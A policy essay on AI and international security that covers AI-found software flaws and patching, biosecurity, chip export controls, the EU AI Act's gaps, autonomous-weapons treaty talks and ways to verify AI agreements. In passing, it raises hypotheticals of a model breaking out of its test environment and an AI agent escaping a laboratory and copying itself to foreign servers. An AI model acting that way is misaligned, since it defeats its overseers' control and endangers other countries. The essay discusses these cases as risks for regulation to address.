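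Patching is going better than these figures suggest. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's own total of 629 patches includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to its reports. That total is 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic (2026) says it has disclosed. Neither figure includes fixes that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners made to their own software. Many of the reports are also recent. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which gives it a reason to criticise a rival source.

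Some reported flaws don't need fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not security flaws. Six were minor, and nine still needed a decision. Cornelißen also cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

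Even so, at the pace of 629 patches in seven months, maintainers would need about four years to clear the remaining reports, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by only four to seven months. Better tools for finding flaws won't bring these timescales closer, because people still have to check the findings. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for them, leaving maintainers to do the checking.

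*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) suggests that defenders may do better to spend money on ending break-ins faster than on finding more flaws. In its example of very cheap attacks, a defender did best by spending all its extra money this way. This cut the expected time that attackers spent inside the system by 62 per cent and the defender's total cost by 38 per cent, compared with a defender who could improve only its ability to find flaws. Developers can also remove features that attackers might abuse, so that there is less to patch. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attempt to do this in 25 open-source projects.

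### Are attackers using the flaws?

Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, and VulnCheck puts that share at a steady 1.4 per cent. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the number of flaws publicly recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. If the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from roughly 670 to 1,400.

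Google's threat researchers count far fewer cases but also see a rise. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that they found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is an increase of about two thirds in the yearly rate. The researchers attribute the rise more to fast attacks on selected high-risk flaws than to a surge in previously unknown ones. They think hackers may be using AI to study patches and attack people who haven't installed them yet, the method that Ament and colleagues tested on Firefox.

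VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 recorded flaws it credits Anthropic with discovering, and concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful defensive programme would also produce a low number, because defenders would fix the flaws before attackers could use them.

The balance between attack and defence depends on the target. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) expects the largest technology companies to pay for the best defences, which will also protect some of their customers. But many other organisations run their own software and have to protect it themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues add that power and water systems may go unpatched for years or decades, because they have to run without interruption or because the software's maker has gone out of business. The same AI model could therefore help defenders more when the target is a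 web browser, which updates itself, but help attackers more when the target is a water plant.

### Why biological weapons are harder to defend against

A software company can send a patch to a billion computers in a day, but a vaccine takes months to develop, test and manufacture, and people have to receive it one at a time. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was unusually fast. An infectious agent keeps spreading in the meantime, and if infections double every week, a 12-week delay in the defence means about 4,000 times as many cases.

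A stronger AI may not be enough to defend against misuse of a weaker one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A single study is thin evidence, but it fits natural epidemics, where the disease usually has a long head start.

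Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that more investment eventually favours defence if defenders can cover every route of attack and if full coverage stops the attack. They left pathogens for later work, but their argument helps here too. Nobody can make a vaccine in advance for every possible pathogen. Masks, cleaner indoor air and drugs that work against whole families of viruses come closer to full coverage because they don't depend on knowing which pathogen will appear.

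Making a biological weapon is hard, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures showed, but stopping one that works may be even harder. The materials and laboratory services that an attacker needs are therefore a good place to intervene, whether or not the attacker has a capable model.

### Three ways to block the spread

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states by controlling chips, weights and access to models. They compare this with the long effort to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from such groups and states.

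Chips are the easiest of these to track because they are physical objects. Under the proposal, sellers would need a licence that named the buyer and any planned resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the buyer said. The chips could also calculate their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known points, and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. Hendrycks and colleagues think these controls would greatly limit what terrorists could do, because the computing power used to build a model predicts its performance, with a correlation above 95 per cent.

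"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends securing model weights well enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who would leak a model on principle. It argues that companies can't keep out the most capable states. Trying to do so could take years, and it would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. The paper also calls for an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

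Companies would then control how people use the models they keep private. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities so that real virologists can still get help. Some protected models have withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone bypassed their safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues would also require government tests and make developers partly liable by default if someone used their model to cause great harm.

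All these measures fail if one developer publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model. Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 shows how soon that can happen. Blocking the spread of capabilities therefore requires China's cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might agree out of self-interest, since it has no more reason than America to want terrorists to have such models. They point out that America helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed, because loose uranium threatened everyone.

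### What have American export controls achieved?

America's export controls are aimed mainly at China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of its most powerful AI chips and the equipment needed to make them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and a year later Washington restricted those too. The Trump administration later allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 and the much stronger H200.

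Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The controls are hard to judge because officials disagree about their purpose. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told 80,000 Hours that there had been very little clarity about the goal. Many people in Washington could support a policy that hurt China without saying what it was supposed to achieve. The controls have not worked if the aim was to stop China from building models close to the American ones, since the best Chinese model was about three months behind in December. They have done better at limiting how much AI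 China can build and run, though America would have some lead in computing power anyway because its companies spend so much more.

The new rule may have a larger effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad. Moonshot would like to keep that access, so its forecast may be overstated. If each new Moonshot model comes out two months behind the leaders and falls another day behind every day, the company's newest model is on average five months behind with a release every six months, and eight months behind with a release every 12 months. Three extra months would be useful to people trying to patch software in hospitals and power stations, but they would not give America lasting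 dominance.

China has partial substitutes for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek says that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Weaker chips are easier to use for serving customers than for training a leading model, because training requires thousands of chips to work closely together for weeks. Huawei's small output also limits how many Nvidia chips it can replace.

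Smuggling weakens the controls further. Smugglers appear to have moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 100,000 chips, more than the equivalent of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believes smuggling takes place, according to PBS News.

US sales policy may matter more than smuggling. Three million H200s, the number in the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate, would give China about three times as much computing power as its companies were renting abroad in 2026. Restricting rentals while allowing sales on that scale makes little sense unless the aim is to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. So far this contradiction has been hard to see because Beijing has been reluctant to let its companies buy H200s.

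For now, America can refuse to sell chips to a third country without China making the sale instead, though this may change as Huawei's output grows. Companies often argue that China will sell the chips if America doesn't. But in the same interview, Toner and Wiblin discussed reports that the United Arab Emirates would get hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's next-generation chips, and pointed out that China could not have made a comparable offer.

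### The case for preparing

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe. But she thinks a permanent block would fail, and would require more and more surveillance as it did.

Her argument rests on the difference between policies that target the most advanced models at any given time, which take huge data centres to train, and policies that target a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner to make smallpox. Terrorists need only the fixed ability, which soon gets cheaper even as the most advanced models cost more.

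Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill takes 100,000 chips, and that the number falls by two thirds each year. After four years it takes about 1,200 chips, and after eight years about 15. A licensing office can keep track of a sale of 100,000 chips but not of every sale of 15. Toner compares this to a world in which making a bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

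Toner instead proposes preparing during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its spread. For cyberattacks, governments could train the operators of power and water systems, get the newest AI defences into common software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease detection, and develop broad vaccines and drugs. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples. Most of these measures don't depend on AI, so they would help even if defenders with a better model couldn't stop attackers with a weaker one.

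A longer buffer is still useful, so Toner supports delaying the release of dangerous abilities and testing for them early. By 2025 OpenAI had said its models were close to helping beginners create known biological threats, which Toner took as a clear enough warning to start preparing at once. In cybersecurity, Anthropic has used the delay to give defenders early access, which it reorganised into three tiers in October 2026, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

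Toner admits that preparation may fail if several new threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much more dangerous. Slow progress on Anthropic's ledger is another reason for doubt, since months of warning help little if nobody has time to act on them. Toner also limits her argument to misuse. She thinks chip controls are more realistic for reducing the number of countries and companies that can train the most advanced models, which need huge numbers of chips.

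The two sides disagree less about the next year or two than about the next ten. Toner has the better case on hacking, because the abilities are already spreading and defenders benefit from having them. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case on biology, where defences may take years to build. A ban on publishing the weights of expert virology models would fit either approach, as long as governments used the time it gained to prepare.

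### What would each approach cost?

Blocking the spread of AI capabilities also keeps useful AI from people who mean no harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and adds that blocking gets harder as more developers can build advanced models. Strict controls would leave the best models with a few companies and the governments that supervise them. In June 2026, for example, the order against exports of an Anthropic model cut off America's allies too.

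Enforcement could also require great effort. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. It worked as well as it did partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Chips play a similar role in AI, but only as long as a dangerous model needs many of them.

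Preparation depends on defenders, who often lack the money or time to do the work. A hospital gains nothing from a warning that its old computers are unsafe if it can't afford to replace them, and a volunteer with 45 new reports to check has to fit them around a job. Governments could pay for this work, but spending on prevention is hard to justify in a budget because nobody sees the attacks it stops. A country that relied on preparation alone would be taking a large risk in biology, where a failure might lead to a pandemic.

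### Do controls sharpen the rivalry?

Chip controls aimed at China have worsened the rivalry in at least one respect by speeding up Beijing's effort to make its own chips, which will eventually weaken the controls. Proposals to build controls into the chips themselves also cause suspicion, because a feature that would let an inspector find a smuggled chip could look like a way for a foreign government to switch off a data centre. In 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20.

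America still had reason to limit what it sold China, because more computing power would have helped China's armed forces as well as its companies. But a control that adds to hostility should bring a clear gain in security, and that gain is hard to show while officials disagree about the control's purpose. The two governments could more easily cooperate on controls on sales to terrorists, because neither would lose by them. However, both kinds of control could involve the same chips and inspections, and China is unlikely to help run a tracking system that America also uses to hold it back. Negotiators would have to find out whether America could trade its chip controls for promises about safety.

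Preparation should usually alarm rivals less than blocking does. Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence, so better defences on both sides can make each less afraid of the other. A patch for a common program protects Chinese banks as well as American ones, and a new antiviral drug works in any country. Even defensive work can cause rivalry, as the exclusion of Chinese companies from Project Glasswing shows, but America could reduce that problem by sharing more of what it finds.

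However, a state that tells everyone about a software flaw gives up the chance to use it against a rival, so its spies may prefer that some flaws stay unfixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that many states are thought to stockpile unknown flaws for their own attacks. The American and Israeli operation against Iran's Natanz nuclear plant used four such flaws in Windows.

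## Which dangers do existing laws and institutions leave uncovered?

Existing rules do fairly well at covering AI products that companies sell in Europe, but they hardly cover armies, intelligence services or unreleased models, which matter most in a rivalry between states. The table lists six dangers, each with the rule that comes closest to covering it.

| Danger | Closest rule | What it leaves out |
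|---|---|---|
| Military use | The laws of war | Any limit written for AI |
| Theft or transfer of weights | EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | A fixed level of security, and deals between governments |
| Open release | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Development of superintelligence | None | Work on models that never go on sale |
| Incidents that cross borders | EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Any duty to warn countries outside the EU |
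| Misuse by non-state groups | Criminal law and cybercrime treaties | The release of general-purpose models that criminals find useful |

Hacking a hospital is a crime almost everywhere, with or without AI. Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention also requires members to outlaw programs designed mainly for hacking. A general-purpose model isn't designed mainly for hacking, so its developer can publish it even if hackers soon download it.

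### How far does the EU AI Act reach?

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the broadest binding law on AI. Under Article 2, it applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Fines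 for breaking these rules can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by armies, intelligence services or private contractors. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion less than it seems to, because if a company sells the same model to banks and to an army, the company must follow the Act but the army's use of the model is still excluded.

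Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military AI from the Act: the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and international law is a better place for rules on military AI. The treaty does limit what the EU can do, but the second reason is less persuasive because international law has no binding rules written for military AI.

The boundary of the exclusion is also unclear. Verfassungsblog, a legal forum, points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. For example, police who use a program to look for a terrorist cell have to comply with the Act, but an intelligence service that uses the same program on the same suspects may not have to. Judges could narrow the exclusion later.

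Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that this exclusion also covers general-purpose models. A company in California could therefore build a superintelligence, use it only for its own research, and have no obligations under the Act. The exclusion makes sense for most products, which can't hurt the public until someone sells them, but less for a model that might break out of its test environment or that spies might steal before its release.

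### What does the Act do about theft and open release?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "an adequate level" of protection against theft but doesn't define it. A Code of Practice fills in the details, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary and that companies can show they comply with the Act in other ways. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but no Chinese company.

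According to the security association ASIS, companies that sign the code must specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They must also check the backgrounds of staff with access to unreleased model weights and have outsiders review their security. But the code doesn't require every company to aim to stop the most capable states, which is the goal of RAND's fifth and highest security level.

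The Code of Practice also exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. This is reasonable, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the best closed models, so the commitment may cover a new model for only a few months. It also ends if the company publishes the weights itself.

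Developers of open models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so the most capable open models have to meet the full requirements. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but the order doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

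### How much do the 2026 delays matter?

The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cobalt, postponed part of the AI Act. The delay affects "high-risk" systems, a separate category from models with systemic risk. Rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of power and water supplies will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to August 2028.

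The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready, which made compliance harder than expected. The new law did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. So the delay has little effect on theft, open release or superintelligence, but it affects the power and water systems that worry security specialists most.

The delay may have a lasting effect on those systems. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already in use when the rules begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030, but private operators have no such deadline. A private water company therefore has 16 more months to install a system that may never have to meet the rules.

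### What do the wider agreements add?

The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed it under President Biden. The treaty requires governments to make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but lets each government choose how to apply this to private companies. Article 3(4) excludes national defence, and Article 3(2) does not require members to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security. Article 3(3) excludes most research and development. These gaps are nearly the same as those in the AI Act, but the treaty also sets no fines, and China has not joined it.

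The United Nations includes nearly every country but has much weaker powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises evidence and doesn't tell governments what to do, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. They could still be useful, because if American and Chinese officials accepted the same account of what a model can do, that would remove one source of disagreement between them.

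The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 has produced no binding rules, though 16 companies promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. In a forum post about what smaller powers can do, Franklin (2026) describes a decline since then. Critics said the Paris summit of February 2025 promoted AI instead of confronting its dangers, and Franklin expected the next summit, in Delhi, to do much the same. In February 2026 the United States refused to endorse the latest international report on AI safety.

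No agreement requires a country to warn others of a serious AI accident. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments took only five months to agree on a convention that requires a country to report a nuclear accident whose radiation might cross its borders. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and copied itself to servers abroad, the developer might have to tell the EU's AI Office, but no convention would require the developer's government to tell India or Brazil.

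### Are there any rules for military AI?

The laws of war apply to AI as they do to any other weapon. Commanders have to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires countries that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would be legal. But each government does its own review and doesn't have to publish the result.

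Governments have also issued several political declarations, but none is binding. The best known is an American one from 2023, endorsed by more than 50 countries. Those countries promise to test military AI thoroughly, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia did not join. A separate series of summits on military AI has lost support. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

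The main attempt to write binding rules concerns autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Diplomats have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, a binding protocol seemed to have wide support. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft treaty within a year, while a Peruvian ambassador suggested two years.

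Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that about 100 countries at the conference favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Most of the other countries replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

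The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text changed on the final night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the promise that the result would be a protocol. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal status left open. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the wording was only that states would "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, calls the outcome a victory for Russia and the United States, while the Swiss chair called it a significant step forward.

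The decision of 21 November requires experts to draft a text during 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should bind anyone. This goes a little further than the discussions of earlier years, which had no deadline for producing a text. But Russia and the United States can still block whatever the experts produce.

A protocol would have bound only the countries that joined it. Russia could have let others write one and stayed out, so its resistance suggests that it thought even a treaty it hadn't signed would harm its interests. The treaty might, for example, have discouraged buyers of Russian weapons or made using those weapons more embarrassing.

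Some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, and most of the world joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because they feared Russia. If the main military powers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, members with a dangerous neighbour might also be tempted to leave.

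Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that attack without human intervention, would leave much of military AI uncovered. Maven, the American targeting system, isn't such a weapon, because a person approves each strike. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, and that in tests a team of 20 using it matched the work of 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the deadly strike on the school in Minab.

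### Why do the gaps persist?

Civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. Ukrainian drones carry a camera and a small computer that can lock on to a moving target, and similar parts could help a farmer's drone follow a tractor. Ukraine says its drones attack only after a person confirms the target. But an enemy can jam the radio link, and the drone must then continue without human control or abandon the attack. The difference between a legal and an illegal drone might therefore be a software setting that its owner could change in the field. A ban on that setting would be very hard to enforce, and banning the parts instead would harm farmers.

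Governments also have ordinary military reasons to keep AI accidents secret. An army that admitted its targeting system had confused buses with missile launchers would show its enemies how to fool it. So other countries are least likely to hear about the accidents they could learn the most from. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026) argues that because AI capabilities are difficult to measure or verify, governments are moving from arms control towards export controls, technical standards and voluntary promises.

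The countries that lead in a technology usually have the most to lose from limits on it. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the countries reluctant to accept binding rules in Geneva were those that already have the technology. But leading states do support some rules. The nuclear powers wanted a treaty to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and Washington restricts the sale of AI chips while resisting limits on its own weapons.

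Companies know much more than governments about what the most advanced models can do. The Federation of American Scientists wants government agencies to have enough technical expertise to judge these capabilities without relying entirely on companies' assurances. The EU's code leaves companies to write the first description of their own risks. Regulators can question that description only if they employ people who understand it, and AI companies pay such people far more than regulators do.

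### What can states that depend on foreign AI do?

Most countries have little say in how the leading AI models are developed. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that seven countries took part in all seven of the prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while 118 took part in none. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers risks "at Union level", so a developer could comply without considering what its model might do to a bank in Kenya.

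Späth argues that no country except the United States and China can realistically secure every part of the AI supply chain, however much it spends. Several parts are each dominated by one or a few companies, and no substitutes are likely soon. Other countries must therefore choose between forms of "managed dependency", which means picking their suppliers, using several where they can, and bargaining over the terms. In June 2026, an American order cut off exports of a version of Mythos, which showed allies that a friendly supplier can also be unreliable.

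Open-weight models make this dependence less risky, because nobody can switch them off from abroad. Späth expects them to give most countries AI that is good enough for their needs, provided the models stay only months behind the best closed ones. A ban on publishing the most dangerous weights might protect smaller countries from terrorists, but it would also make them more dependent on Washington and Beijing. So they are likely to support limits on autonomous weapons more readily than limits on open models.

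Some middle powers have more leverage than others. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. But both depend on American technology, and Taiwan also depends on American protection, so neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan could easily use its position against the United States.

The EU can also set conditions for access to its market. Franklin wants middle powers to do more of this by requiring every company operating in their territory to disclose its safety practices and report incidents. Many companies would then follow the same rules elsewhere, since one set of procedures is cheaper than several. Franklin also hopes that Europe's quarrels with Washington will make it a more credible partner for Beijing, and that a later American government might join whatever the two agree. Franklin admits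 that the argument relies heavily on hope. Conditions on market access have worked for privacy law, but they give Europe no influence over a model that an American or Chinese army keeps for itself.

### Should rules wait until the technology settles?

Some of the gaps may be sensible, because lawmakers who act too early can regulate the wrong thing, and a treaty is much harder to correct than a company's policy. For example, the EU's AI Act set deadlines for high-risk systems before the technical standards existed, and lawmakers then had to postpone those deadlines. The Act also used a threshold of training compute to identify dangerous models, but DeepSeek built R1, which came close to the best American models in early 2025, on a base model trained with only about a third of that amount.

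Experts also disagree about what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists describes three camps. The first thinks AI is overhyped and worries about fraud and wasted money, the second sees a powerful but ordinary technology like electricity, and the third expects systems that could escape human control. Each camp would write different rules, and a strict treaty based on one view could prove misguided if another were right.

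The main reply is that waiting is also risky. The federation suggests asking, for any policy, whether better evidence will arrive in time to change course. For autonomous weapons, it may not arrive in time. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones have already chosen and struck targets by themselves in a few cases, though no army uses them widely. Once armies have bought thousands of such weapons and built their training around them, they will have much more to lose from a ban. For this reason, in an August statement published by the ICRC, the UN secretary-general and the head of the Red Cross urged governments to set limits "before these weapons proliferated beyond control".

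Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before armies used it on a large scale, as in 1995, when members of the conventional weapons treaty banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Unlike AI, those lasers were simple to define and of little interest to generals, which made them an easier case.

The objection is strongest against detailed technical limits. A rule that depends on a model's size or design will quickly become outdated, so someone needs the power to update it, as the Commission can with the AI Act's threshold. The objection is weaker against duties to report serious accidents, warn other countries, or keep a named officer responsible for each attack. Those duties don't depend on how the technology works, and they would be worth having whichever of the three camps is right.

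## Could rival states agree on limits and check them?

Rivals can agree to limit a technology without trusting each other if each prefers shared limits to a race and can spot cheating in time to respond. The United States and China may meet the first condition for some dangers from AI. The second is harder to meet, because an inspector can learn very little about an AI system from the outside, and its owners have good reason to keep its inner workings secret.

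### Why AI is hard to inspect

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think that arms control depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely it has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Warships are easy to tell from ferries, so a rival can count them without boarding them. Inspectors have to go inside a nuclear reactor to check whether it serves a power company or a bomb programme, but they learn almost nothing there about the country's tanks or aircraft.

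Limits on military AI would be hard to check because military and civilian uses look alike and inspections could expose secrets. Software that plans routes for delivery vans can also plan them for ammunition trucks. To find out which it does, an inspector might need to see the code, the training data and the army's plans for using it. A rival with that knowledge could work out how to fool the system, and a competitor could copy it. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" of arms control, where any access sufficient to verify compliance is also a security risk. They therefore reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

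They also expect AI to move other weapons into the dead zone. A self-steering cargo ship needs no crew quarters, so a navy could put missiles on one and it would still look like any other cargo ship. An army could retrain a fleet of farm drones for reconnaissance in hours instead of months.

The argument is strongest against limits on how states use AI. If an agreement instead limited the size of all training runs, inspectors would not have to distinguish military from civilian work. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that this would avoid the problem, because they think checks on the most general models would probably expose algorithms and data. But arms inspections have had to protect trade secrets before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a factory cover equipment unrelated to the inspection.

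### Could states make military AI recognisable?

Vaynman and Volpe want the leading producers of AI to keep military systems visibly different from civilian ones, rather than limit AI itself. A group of states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or separate networks, and produce explanations that a person can follow. Members would audit each other. Other countries would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI from the group, much as nuclear exporters require their customers to accept inspections.

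Rockets offer a precedent for checking limits on AI. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had moved missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and burned liquid fuel. These differences made the two easy to tell apart, although nobody had introduced them to help inspectors.

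Companies might join an agreement for fear of losing business if they stayed out. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost it $600 million a year in sales. Governments could apply similar pressure by buying AI only from companies that join, though this may have less effect because most of the leading AI companies' customers are private. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also shows that a military customer may want fewer restrictions.

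The bigger weakness is that although a watermark can prove a system is military, a system without one isn't necessarily civilian, since a general who wanted to surprise an enemy would leave it off. The American armed forces also use versions of models that banks and programmers use, so separate military systems would mean giving up some of the benefit of commercial progress. The cartel would be most useful for weapons that states want their rivals to notice, to deter them. It would do little about a company that built a superintelligence for its own research.

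### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Most plans for checking an AI agreement start with chips. Chips are comparable to enriched uranium only while a dangerous model needs many of them, and anyone who has a finished model can copy it in a day. Inspectors can find traces of uranium enrichment on a wall years later, but a computation leaves no trace unless someone records it.

Nuclear diplomacy is more useful as a guide to which agreements rivals will sign. The superpowers agreed to limits they could check. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow would accept no more than three. The first agreements on missiles, in 1972, limited launchers that each side could count by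 satellite.

The treaty banning biological weapons, also from 1972, shows the risk of agreeing to limits without inspections. It covered a dual-use technology that needs only modest laboratories. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a vast biological weapons programme.

### What could inspectors check?

Inspectors could start by counting chips, using licences and location checks like those Hendrycks and colleagues propose for exports. China would have to open its own chip factories to them as well as report its imports. The count would still miss many of the chips that smugglers and others had moved before it began.

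Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites, and inspectors could check electricity records and visit sites. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts stands out, but one with 5,000 H100 chips could be harder to spot because it might draw only 4 to 10 megawatts, about as much as a large factory.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for checking large training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it held, a short code that would change if the weights did but that nobody could turn back into them. The developer would log the whole run. Inspectors would later pick a few stretches of the log at random, repeat the calculations and compare the results with the fingerprints.

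Suppose the log has 10,000 segments and the developer has falsified 100 of them to hide forbidden work. Inspectors who repeat 300 segments chosen at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. They could do this on a sealed computer at the developer's site, so the training data would never leave the site. But no two hostile states have tried such a system, and each side would worry about hidden features in chips the other had designed.

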